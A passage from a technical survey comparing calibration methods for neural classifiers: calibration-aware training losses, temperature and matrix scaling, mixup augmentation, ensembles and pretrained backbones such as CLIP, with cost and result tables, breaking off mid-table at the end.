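The gains that most clearly survived temperature scaling came with higher accuracy. NeSCal raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.3 to 77.2 per cent, and focal loss raised the WideResNet's from 76.8 to 78.5. The advantage of both losses came from training a better classifier. Temperature scaling still helped the classifier trained with NeSCal, while the one trained with focal loss hardly needed it.

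## Accuracy, tuning, data and computing costs

NeSCal, and in a few cases focal loss, can beat cross-entropy even after temperature scaling. But tuning such a loss means training a new network for each candidate setting, while a post-hoc method needs only one trained network and some labelled examples. Either approach can change which class a model predicts or which predictions it ranks as most reliable.

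### A budget for five coefficients

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* compares eight losses. MMCE and MDCA had up to six candidate weights each, and margin-based smoothing had up to 25 combinations of weight and margin. Soft AvUC has three settings with three candidate values each. Training all 27 combinations would have taken too long, so the team tuned the settings one at a time.

Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy took 3,430 seconds (about 57 minutes) on one GPU. The table compares one such run, followed by temperature scaling, with five runs with another loss, each using a different coefficient, assuming that every run takes equally long.

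| Plan | Networks trained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 1 | 57 minutes and about 2 seconds |
| Five coefficients, one run each | 5 | 4 hours 46 minutes |
| Five coefficients, two runs each | 10 | 9 hours 32 minutes |

Training went through 45,000 images 200 times, at about 2,600 images per second. At that rate, processing the 5,000 validation images would take about two seconds. The search for the best temperature then uses only the 50,000 stored logits and takes a fraction of a second.

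Training is noisy, so it is sensible to run each coefficient twice. For a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, the NLL had a standard deviation of 0.025 across runs, while label smoothing's NLL was 0.018 worse, a smaller difference. The team therefore averaged two runs per setting during tuning.

NeSCal's penalty adds less than 1 per cent to the training time of an image network, so the extra computing time comes mainly from the search over 35 combinations of settings on CIFAR-100. The team saved time by branching all of them off one ordinary training run. For the ResNet-50, the branches still took about 15 hours for each random seed, as long as about 20 full cross-entropy runs of 45 minutes each.

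The same computing time could instead train an ensemble. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* reports results for five networks trained from different random seeds on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Averaging their probabilities raised the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 71.7 to 78.1 per cent. The NLL fell from 0.485 to 0.377, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.326. Each prediction from the ensemble takes five times as much computation as one after a coefficient sweep, which keeps only one of its five networks.

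### Choosing by ECE or by NLL

The best coefficient depends on the measure used to choose it. Across the eleven settings of the eight-loss comparison, tuning NeSCal on validation ECE instead of NLL lowered the test ECE by 0.85 percentage points on average but raised the NLL by 0.017. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 3.95 to 2.47 per cent while the NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871. Cross-entropy had an NLL of 0.878, so tuning on ECE removed about nine-tenths of NeSCal's NLL advantage over it.

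Temperature scaling largely removes the conflict between choosing a network by NLL and choosing one by ECE. Scaling the network chosen by NLL gave an ECE of 1.6 per cent and an NLL of 0.794, both lower than those of the network chosen by ECE. Someone who cannot recalibrate has to decide which measure matters more.

Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in small minibatches also affect penalties that estimate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 128 predictions with confidences near 0.8, spread evenly across 15 narrow bins, the average gap is about 0.11. If all the predictions fell into one bin, it would be about 0.03. A binned penalty can therefore reward a network for making its confidences more alike without improving its calibration. Karandikar's team used batches of 512, which would halve the chance gap compared with batches of 128.

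To measure calibration error, Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for chance gaps between confidence and accuracy. The number of examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the usual estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

### Accuracy, abstention and distillation

Calibration-aware training losses can lower accuracy, as some results from Wang's and Karandikar's teams showed. In the eight-loss comparison, focal loss reduced accuracy from 64.3 to 62.4 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet and from 90.4 to 89.2 per cent on Covertype. MMCE reduced it from 95.1 to 94.3 per cent for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. In other cases, label smoothing and focal loss raised accuracy.

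A training loss can also harm a model in ways that accuracy does not measure. In selective classification, a model answers only when it is confident enough and passes the other cases to a person. This depends on how the model ranks cases by confidence, because the least confident should be the most likely to be wrong. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently worsened this ranking across a range of large-scale tasks and network designs.

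Their explanation rests on the gradients of the loss. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds α(yₖ − 1/K) to the gradient for the logit of class k. If the predicted class is right with probability q, the average addition for its logit is

α(q − 1/K).

Label smoothing adds α(p − 1/K) to the expected gradient on the top logit, where α is the smoothing strength, p is the probability that the prediction is right and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, this is 0.085 for a prediction that is right 95 per cent of the time and 0.045 for one that is right 55 per cent of the time, so label smoothing pushes down the top logit of the more reliable prediction almost twice as hard. With unlimited data, the predictions would still be ranked correctly by confidence, because the best output under label smoothing rises with the true probability. The harm to the ranking must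 therefore come from how networks learn from limited data.

Results were more mixed in the eight-loss comparison, where label smoothing improved abstention for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 but margin-based smoothing did badly for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Margin-based smoothing was slightly more accurate than cross-entropy (93.9 against 93.7 per cent), but its error rate among retained predictions, averaged over all cut-off points, was 1.12 per cent, compared with about 0.66. Temperature scaling only lowered this to 1.11 per cent, because a single temperature hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence.

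Label smoothing can also harm distillation, where a smaller network learns to copy a larger one, as Müller's team showed in their 2019 digit experiment. This matters only to developers who plan to distil the network.

### Labels needed to fit a corrector

Kumar and colleagues analysed how many labelled examples post-hoc methods need to reach a calibration error of ε. Ignoring constant factors, scaling methods such as temperature and Platt scaling need 1/ε² examples, while histogram binning with B bins needs B/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples with either method.

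The factor B arises because each of the B bins needs its own labels. If 80 per cent of the predictions in a bin are correct, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.4, so estimating the bin's accuracy with a standard error of 0.02 takes (0.4/0.02)² = 400 labels. Fifteen such bins need 6,000 labels, and 100 need 40,000. A temperature is one number fitted on all the examples together, so about 400 labels are enough for similar precision. However, more labels do not help if no single temperature can correct the network's errors.

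Kumar and colleagues group isotonic regression with the scaling methods, but their theorem covers only functions with a fixed number of parameters, and isotonic regression adds steps as data accumulate. By standard statistical theory for smooth curves, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε³, as if it used 1/ε bins. In the example above, that would mean 50 bins and about 20,000 labels.

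Kumar's team also proposed a compromise called scaling-binning. It fits a smooth curve on one part of the calibration set, chooses bins with equal numbers of predictions on a second part, and averages the curve's values within each bin on a third. These values vary much less than the labels do, so the averages are more precise. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs 1/ε² + B examples. With 100 bins, its calibration error was 35 per cent lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as large on ImageNet.

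### Do training losses avoid held-out data?

The training losses needed a validation set for tuning in both the eight-loss comparison and the work of Hebbalaguppe's team. On CIFAR, this set was 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Temperature scaling then used the same images to fit the temperature, so it needed no additional labels.

One advantage of a training loss is that, once its coefficient is fixed, a practitioner can train the final network on all 50,000 images, whereas a temperature has to be fitted on images the network has not seen. Cross-validation also allows the final network to use all the images, by fitting the temperature on predictions from several networks, each trained without part of the data, but it requires extra training runs.

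Skipping the tuning is risky for NeSCal too. None of the three rules tested for choosing the starting epoch from measurements made during ordinary training worked consistently across datasets. One rule, based on the entropy of the predictions, came within 0.001 of the tuned NLL for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, but on Jannis it raised the NLL by 0.447.

### Fitting and prediction time

Fitting a corrector is usually quick. Berta and colleagues have published the stored predictions for all the experiments in *CalArena*, a total of only 1.71 gigabytes, so that researchers can test new methods without training any networks. Every combination of model and task needs its own corrector, but a corrector can be as small as a single number, as with each of the 40 temperatures for the facial-attribute network.

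Training losses usually add no computation at prediction time, while post-hoc correctors add varying amounts. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn–Abers prediction increased processor time at prediction by 140 per cent on average and Platt scaling by 47 per cent, while beta calibration and isotonic regression made almost no difference. Venn–Abers prediction is slow because it runs two isotonic regressions for each new case. Platt scaling takes only a few arithmetic operations, so the 47 per cent increase probably reflects the software and some very fast base models.

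In one set of experiments, recalibration roughly doubled peak memory use during training. Its effect on training time depended on the model. CatBoost often trained faster because it had fewer examples to learn from, while TabICL became much slower because it predicts slowly and had to make predictions for the whole calibration set.

Correctors that need more than the classifier's original output can require far more computation. The method in *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* works well with three altered copies of each image, which means running the classifier four times per prediction instead of once.

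### Correctors that change the predicted class

Flexible correctors can also reduce accuracy, and in segmentation the drop can be large. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* fitted correctors on 50 labelled images and applied them to ensembles of five networks. The table shows results for ensembles that average logits, on Cityscapes (20 classes) and BraTS, a set of 3D brain tumour scans (five classes).

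| Corrector | Cityscapes, NLL | Cityscapes, Dice | BraTS, NLL | BraTS, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 79.4% | 0.523 | 76.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.338 | 79.4% | 0.029 | 76.9% |
| Matrix scaling | 0.404 | 73.4% | 0.008 | 68.4% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.324 | 70.4% | 0.008 | 67.6% |
| Separate matrix for each predicted class, prediction kept | 0.327 | 79.4% | 0.007 | 76.9% |

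On the brain scans, matrix scaling changed the predicted class of only about 0.1 per cent of voxels (3D pixels). The Dice score still fell by 8.5 points because the tumours fill a small part of each scan.

The study offers two explanations. The networks had trained on a mixture of cross-entropy and a loss that rewards overlap, whereas the correctors minimised cross-entropy alone, and the calibration set was small. The first explanation cannot fully account for the result, because an ideal corrector for cross-entropy might reduce overlap but would not make individual voxels less accurate. But of the labels that matrix scaling changed on BraTS, 75 per cent went from correct to wrong and 19 per cent from wrong to correct. On Cityscapes the shares were 50 and 30 per cent. The fitted matrices must therefore have been poor, although using more than 25 calibration images hardly improved calibration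 scores.

Matrix scaling's problems come partly from using logits as input. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the output of matrix scaling. Dirichlet calibration avoids this by using log probabilities, which lowered the NLL on Cityscapes, but the Dice score was still poor.

The corrector in the last row of the table is flexible but does not change any predictions. It fits a separate matrix for each predicted class and constrains the matrix so that this class keeps the highest probability. Its parameter count grows with the cube of the number of classes, reaching 8,020 for Cityscapes, so the method suits only problems with few classes. The constraint had a clear drawback only on a two-class road-mapping task, where the unconstrained version had a slightly lower NLL (0.066 against 0.067) but a Dice score one point lower.

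*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports that most post-hoc methods did little harm to accuracy on two-class tasks. Across four datasets, isotonic regression changed the Dice score by between −0.6 and +1.6 per cent in relative terms, and beta calibration never lowered it. Histogram binning with ten bins lowered it by up to 3.4 per cent, and Meta-cal, a more elaborate method, lowered it by between 8 and 53 per cent.

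### Costs by method

The table sets out the main costs of each method, assuming that the practitioner tunes each training loss on validation data.

| Method | Networks to train | Use of held-out labels | Extra work per prediction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | One or more per strength | Choosing the strength | None | Worse abstention and distillation |
| Focal loss | One or more per value of γ | Choosing γ | None | Lower accuracy on some tasks |
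| MMCE, MDCA, soft AvUC | One or more per combination | Choosing weights and other settings | None | Noisy penalties in small batches |
| NeSCal | Equivalent of about 20 for 35 combinations on CIFAR-100 | Choosing the starting epoch and weight | None | Settings that do not suit a new dataset |
| Temperature scaling | One | Fitting one number | Almost none | Too rigid for some errors |
| Matrix scaling | One | Fitting a number of parameters that grows with the square of the number of classes | Little | Changed predictions |
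| Histogram binning | One | Estimating a rate for every bin | Little | Merged confidences, changed predictions |
| Isotonic regression | One | Fitting a curve, with more labels than a temperature needs | Almost none | Merged confidences, probabilities of 0 or 1 |
| Venn–Abers prediction | One | Fitting a curve, as for isotonic regression | 140% more processor time on average | Slow predictions |
| Corrector using three altered images | One | Fitting a small network | Three more runs of the classifier | Higher ECE in some tests |

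## How data augmentation changes the comparison

Most image classifiers train on altered copies of their training images, a practice known as data augmentation. It takes little extra work and usually raises accuracy, so practitioners use it however they handle calibration. Some kinds of augmentation also lower the network's confidence. A network trained with them may not need a calibration-aware loss, and may even need its confidence raised afterwards.

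### Keeping labels and mixing them

The usual augmentation for CIFAR pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random crop of the original size and flips some of the crops left to right. Other methods add noise. A cropped or flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays the same. The varied images are harder to memorise, which limits overfitting, but the target for the true class is still a probability of 1. AugMix, a more elaborate method, blends several altered copies of an image with the original and keeps the original's label.

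Mixup blends two different images, and their labels as well:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. If α is small, such as 0.1, most weights are close to 0 or 1 and one image dominates. If α is 1, all weights are equally likely.

Suppose mixup blends a cat image with a dog image at λ = 0.7. Each pixel becomes 0.7 times its value in the cat image plus 0.3 times its value in the dog image, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly these probabilities. Predicting 0.99 for the cat and 0.01 for the dog would raise the loss to 1.39. The network therefore cannot keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits.

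The effect on labels is similar to that of label smoothing. With α = 1, the dominant image has an average weight of 0.75. If there are ten equally common classes, its class has an average target of 0.775 and every other class has 0.025, the same targets as label smoothing with strength 0.25. With α = 0.1, the equivalent strength is about 0.06.

### Mixup without recalibration

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that mixup generally improved calibration on image and text datasets. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18. Moderate mixup means an α of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

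| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Moderate mixup | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Networks trained using mixup with α = 1 were about as accurate as those trained with moderate mixup, but they were strongly underconfident. As with label smoothing, a badly chosen strength is therefore hard to detect from accuracy alone.

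To find out whether the mixed images or the soft labels improved calibration, the team also trained networks on mixed images that kept the hard label of the nearer image. These networks did not get the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the soft labels seem essential. The team left temperature scaling out of these comparisons because it "will generally produce well-calibrated scores".

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analysed a simple case with two equally common classes. Each class's features follow a normal distribution in p dimensions, with mean θ for one class and −θ for the other, and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier estimates θ from n training examples and uses the estimate θ̂ to compute the log-odds 2θ̂ᵀx/σ². The paper proves that a suitable form of mixup lowers the ECE when p is comparable to n, but that mixup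 raises it when p is much smaller than n.

A short calculation shows why. Noise makes the estimate θ̂ too long, so the classifier is overconfident, and the temperature that corrects it is about

1 + σ²p / (n‖θ‖²).

If the training set is balanced, mixup shrinks θ̂ by a constant factor, which has the same effect as a temperature of (2α + 1)/(α + 1), or 1.5 when α = 1. Suppose ‖θ‖ = σ. With as many dimensions as examples, the correct temperature is 2, so mixup helps. With 100 times as many examples as dimensions, it is 1.01, and mixup makes the classifier underconfident. In this model, mixup is equivalent to a temperature chosen before training, and a fitted temperature would do better. In a neural network, mixup also changes the features, so we can't use this model to determine which method is better there.

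In *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) report results that fit this account. They averaged their results over several large networks for each dataset, using networks pretrained on ImageNet for the photographs of birds and cars.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup with ARC | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
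| CIFAR-10 | 3.41% | 4.35% | 1.62% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57% | 3.71% | 2.42% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| SVHN | 1.90% | 5.00% | 2.17% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Birds | 2.39% | 14.22% | 4.95% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Cars | 2.06% | 18.13% | 2.84% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were badly calibrated. Maroñas and colleagues object that mixup lowers confidence regardless of how uncertain the data are. Their remedy, ARC, adds a penalty on the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each minibatch. Without mixup, ARC barely changed the ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because such penalties have little effect on memorised training images. ARC worked much better with mixup, perhaps because mixed images are harder to classify.

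### Mixup after temperature scaling

*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2021 study that found restrained networks less calibratable, put mixup to the same test. It compared mixup with ordinary training in 48 settings, using four sizes of ResNet, four datasets and three strengths of mixup. Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of them. After scaling, it had the higher ECE in 39 and tied in two. The table shows the ECE of the ResNet-50 before and after scaling, in per cent.

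| Dataset | Ordinary | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.67 → 0.87 | 1.89 → 1.03 | 9.48 → 1.21 | 13.7 → 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 → 0.79 | 2.22 → 1.07 | 6.25 → 1.15 | 11.5 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 → 2.41 | 6.63 → 1.87 | 3.89 → 2.63 | 7.44 → 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 → 1.23 | 7.51 → 1.28 | 3.92 → 1.46 | 7.44 → 1.65 |

The main exception was weak mixup on CIFAR-100, which beat ordinary training for all four networks even after scaling. Results with histogram binning were similar overall, with mixup doing worse in 15 of 18 comparisons on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets.

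Most of the differences in ECE after scaling are only a few tenths of a percentage point. The paper's appendix also reports NLL after scaling, which is more favourable to mixup. Mixup lowered NLL by 0.04 to 0.07 on average on CIFAR-100 and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. It raised NLL slightly on SVHN and by 0.18 to 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the largest increases were in deep networks that had also become less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the recalibrated mixup network therefore usually gives better probability estimates, even where its ECE is slightly higher.

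Wang and colleagues traced the higher ECE to the soft labels by mixing only some parts of the data. The table shows results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. The last row shows their own method, mixup inference in training (MIT).

| What the method mixes | ECE | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 2.41% | 0.98 | 73.9% |
| Images and labels (mixup, α = 1) | 2.66% | 0.90 | 77.8% |
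| Labels only | 4.55% | 1.20 | 75.1% |
| Images only | 2.10% | 0.95 | 74.5% |
| Images of the same class | 1.82% | 1.00 | 72.9% |
| Images, then separates the outputs (MIT) | 1.97% | 0.80 | 77.7% |

Temperature scaling reverses the conclusion of the 2019 hard-label test. Mixing the images but not the labels did not give mixup's calibration benefit before scaling, but after scaling it gave a lower ECE than full mixup. Soft labels lower confidence, which temperature scaling can also do, and they make the remaining calibration errors harder to correct. However, dropping them loses most of mixup's accuracy gain.

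MIT tries to keep both advantages. It blends the same two images twice, with different weights λ₁ and λ₂, and runs the network on both blends. If the network's outputs f₁ and f₂ blend in the same proportions as the images, the output for the first original image is

[(1 − λ₂)f₁ − (1 − λ₁)f₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂).

For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the two blends have "cat" logits of 5 and −1, solving for the original images gives logits of 7 for the first and −3 for the second. The network then trains on these recovered logits with the ordinary hard labels. The version in the table also separates and remixes the signals inside the network.

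After temperature scaling, this version had a lower average NLL than ordinary training on all four datasets, by 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.13 on Tiny-ImageNet but only 0.01 on SVHN. Its average accuracy was also higher on all four. Augmentation can therefore bring gains that remain after recalibration.

### Underconfidence that adds up

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, which lowers confidence wherever they disagree. Suppose four networks classify photographs as cats or dogs, each with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If three predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", the average probability of "cat" is 0.65, but the true probability is 0.94. If all four predict "cat", the average is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.996. Every network is calibrated, yet the ensemble is strongly underconfident. Real networks share many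 mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

Averaging therefore suits overconfident networks, but it can harm calibration when they are trained with mixup, which lowers confidence. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested three kinds of ensemble built from WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding mixup raised accuracy in every case but worsened the ECE. Label smoothing also worsened the ECE on CIFAR-10, especially at strengths of 0.2 or more. Focal loss lowers confidence too, so combining it with mixup or an ensemble carries the same risk.

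Augmentation that leaves labels unchanged avoids the problem. An ensemble of four networks that share most of their weights, trained with AugMix, had an ECE of 1.02 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.96 per cent on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup raised these figures to 1.71 and 4.19 per cent.

Wen and colleagues propose CAMixup, which applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After every epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy for each class on validation data, then switches mixup on or off for that class. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup in more than 80 per cent of epochs for cats and dogs, but in fewer than 10 per cent for cars and ships, which are easier to recognise. In the AugMix ensembles, replacing mixup with CAMixup lowered the ECE to 0.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.35 per cent on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by at most 0.05 points. Like temperature scaling, CAMixup needs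 labelled held-out data.

Temperature scaling can also correct the underconfidence if applied to the whole ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend averaging the networks first and then fitting one temperature to the average. In the four-network example, a temperature of 0.25 raises 0.65 to 0.92 and 0.8 to 0.996, so both are close to correct. Fitting a temperature to each network separately would change nothing, because each is already calibrated. The correction also requires temperatures below 1, which would be ruled out by the safeguard Mattei and Loureiro suggested for very accurate models.

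Wen's team found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup further lowered the ECE on ordinary test data. They still regard scaling as a complement to their method rather than a substitute, because it doesn't remove the cause of the miscalibration. Mixup trains a network to give less confident predictions even for images whose class is clear, and a single temperature cannot correct this for some classes without also affecting the others.

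### When classes overlap

The strongest theoretical case for mixup concerns data in which the same input can belong to more than one class. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove that temperature scaling can fail badly on such data, even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities.

In the simplest construction, each of k classes is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The classes come in pairs whose intervals overlap, and different pairs lie far apart. Within an overlap, each of the two classes has a probability of one half. The proof assumes that the network has memorised the training set, so at every training point the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than ln k, while the others stay close together. It also assumes that the labelled class's logit hardly changes near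 many of these points.

Suppose ten classes form five pairs, and the two classes in each pair overlap completely. Near a training point labelled 1, the network gives class 1 a high logit and, in the simplest case, equal low logits to the other nine. The correct forecast is 1/2 for class 1 and 1/2 for its partner, class 2. But temperature scaling has to give the other nine classes equal probabilities. At best, it gives class 1 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18, for a log loss of 1.79, compared with 0.69 for the correct forecast. With k classes, the excess loss is ½ ln(k − 1), which is 3.45 for 1,000 classes.

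Mixup helps because a point where classes overlap often lies between training points of both classes, so training on blends gives both some probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that with mixup the error stays below a constant, regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. In more than one dimension, the proof requires blending d + 1 nearby points, where d is the number of dimensions, and further assumptions about how the classes are arranged. They conjecture that blending two points is enough for real networks.

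The theorem applies to temperature scaling, not to post-hoc recalibration in general. In the ten-class example, matrix scaling could learn that classes 1 and 2 are confused and assign each the correct probability of one half. But if the classes overlap only partly, the network may give the same output inside and outside the overlap, and matrix scaling cannot reduce the resulting refinement error.

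The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They created overlap by pairing the classes of standard image datasets and giving some training images the label of the paired class. With half the labels changed on CIFAR-10, a temperature-scaled ResNeXt-50 had an NLL of 5.95, compared with 1.77 for mixup without scaling. But a forecast of 10 per cent for every class has an NLL of only 2.30, and a high enough temperature brings any network close to that forecast, so the fitted temperature must have been far from the best one. The same problem appears in a test with two overlapping normal distributions, where the NLL after scaling was at least 3.73 at the two higher levels of overlap, while a forecast of 50 per cent for each class would have given 0.69.

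The ordinary networks were also trained without weight decay or data augmentation, because the theory assumes that networks memorise their training data. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that weight decay and augmentation affect calibration, and that earlier studies which used them found larger benefits from temperature scaling. A fairer test would compare mixup with networks trained on cropped and flipped images, and recalibrate both with a properly fitted temperature and with matrix scaling.

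### Newer kinds of mixing

A blend of two images can resemble a third class or nothing at all, so its mixed label may be wrong. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove a lower bound on the chance of a wrong label. The bound rises with the distance between the two classes and is highest for an even blend. Using a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found that blending only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than blending only pairs further apart. Their method therefore blends similar images more strongly than dissimilar ones. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) also argues that unrealistic blends contribute little to calibration, and instead mixes what the images depict while keeping the objects whole.

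*CalibrateMix* (2025) applies a guided form of mixup to classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. On ImageNet, this lowered the ECE of one such classifier, SoftMatch, from 9.9 to 7.6 per cent and left its error rate almost unchanged at about 40 per cent. Because accuracy barely changed, lower confidence alone could explain the gain.

Some developers use mixup instead of recalibration. *ADC-RANet* (2026) studies image classifiers that stop at an intermediate exit once the prediction there is confident enough, so overconfidence makes them stop too soon. Mixup affects every exit and adds no computation at prediction time. But a separate temperature for each exit would also add almost no computation, and could correct exits that differ in how overconfident they are.

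Mixup also seems to combine better with distillation than label smoothing did in the experiment by Müller's team. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained small student networks on CIFAR-100 and found that adding mixup lowered their ECE at every distillation temperature tested. This temperature softens the outputs during distillation and is separate from the one fitted in recalibration. Higher distillation temperatures lowered the ECE further but also reduced accuracy.

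### Whether to augment the calibration set

If the finished system will classify ordinary images, the calibration set should contain ordinary images, so that the recalibration method is fitted to the kind of predictions it will later correct. This matters most for mixup. Rahaman and Thiery attribute the underconfidence of mixup networks partly to the difference between the blended images used for training and the images the networks later classify. Such a network may look well calibrated on blended calibration images with soft labels, because it was trained to match those labels. The fitted temperature would then be close to 1 and would not correct the underconfidence on ordinary images.

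Crops and noise cause a milder version of the problem. If they make the calibration images harder than those in deployment, the network makes more mistakes during calibration and the fitted temperature is likely to be too high. Augmentation is also a poor substitute for more labels, since ten altered copies of each of 5,000 images still provide only 5,000 independent labels.

The advice changes if the system averages its predictions over several altered copies of each input. The calibration images should then go through the same procedure, just as an ensemble needs a temperature fitted to its averaged predictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) fitted a temperature of 1.35 to predictions averaged over altered copies, and 1.19 to predictions averaged over runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Neither temperature changed the ECE much, but the difference between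 them is a reason to fit a new one whenever the prediction procedure changes.

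## Pretrained vision backbones: frozen, fine-tuned and prompted

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Developers often start instead from a backbone that someone else has trained on millions of images, and adapt it with a few hundred or a few thousand of their own. They can choose the loss for the adaptation but not for the pretraining, and the effect of that choice depends on how many weights the adaptation updates.

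### What a loss can change in a small head

The cheapest option is to freeze the backbone and train one new linear layer, the head, on its features. If h is the feature vector of an image, the head computes the logits Wh + b. Matrix scaling turns these into

A(Wh + b) + c = (AW)h + (Ab + c),

which is another linear head on the same features. Temperature and vector scaling also produce linear heads. With a frozen backbone, a calibration-aware loss and these correctors therefore choose from the same set of models. The loss has more freedom within that set: with 768 features and ten classes it can adjust 7,690 numbers, while matrix scaling fits 110. But neither can restore a difference between images that the frozen features do not record.

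A small head can still become overconfident, because a linear head on 768 features can almost always classify all 160 training images correctly when there are 16 for each of ten classes. A penalty that estimates calibration error on those images would then be of little use, as with larger networks. If the developer sets aside 40 of the images for temperature scaling, fitting the temperature adds only about 0.01 to the expected log loss, but the head loses a quarter of its training data.

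### Differences between model families

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested whether the choice of backbone still matters after recalibration. They compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, fitting a temperature for each on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images and measuring the ECE on the rest. The ECEs of several families overlapped before temperature scaling but separated clearly afterwards. At a given accuracy, vision transformers had a lower ECE than BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets, and BiT had a lower ECE than SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels. Larger models within a family were usually more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so changing a BiT model's size could not make it match a vision transformer on both accuracy and calibration.

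More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For a small BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 per cent. For a larger one, it was 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 per cent. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. Minderer's team suspected that architecture explains much of the difference in calibration between model families, although the families also differed in how they were trained.

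Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Attention*, found that the calibration advantage of transformers largely disappears after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, their vision transformer had an ECE of 3.3 per cent after scaling, compared with 2.8 per cent for a WideResNet. However, their transformers misclassified between 25 and 34 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, whereas pretrained transformers usually misclassify only a few per cent. They probably trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained backbones.

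### One temperature for many tasks

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. It can classify images without training on the task, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns the image into a vector v and each prompt into a vector t. The logit for class k is

zₖ = 100 · cos(v, tₖ).

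For example, cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 give logits of 28, 26 and 25 and a confidence of 0.84. The factor of 100 works like a temperature that stays the same for every task. Dividing the logits by 1.5 would lower the confidence to 0.71.

Fitting a temperature normally requires labels from the task, which zero-shot models are meant to work without. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, fitted one temperature per CLIP model on ImageNet and reused it on other datasets with other prompts. The table shows average ECE on three datasets for four of their nine models. LAION and YFCC are public collections of images with text from the web.

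| CLIP model and pretraining data | No scaling | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
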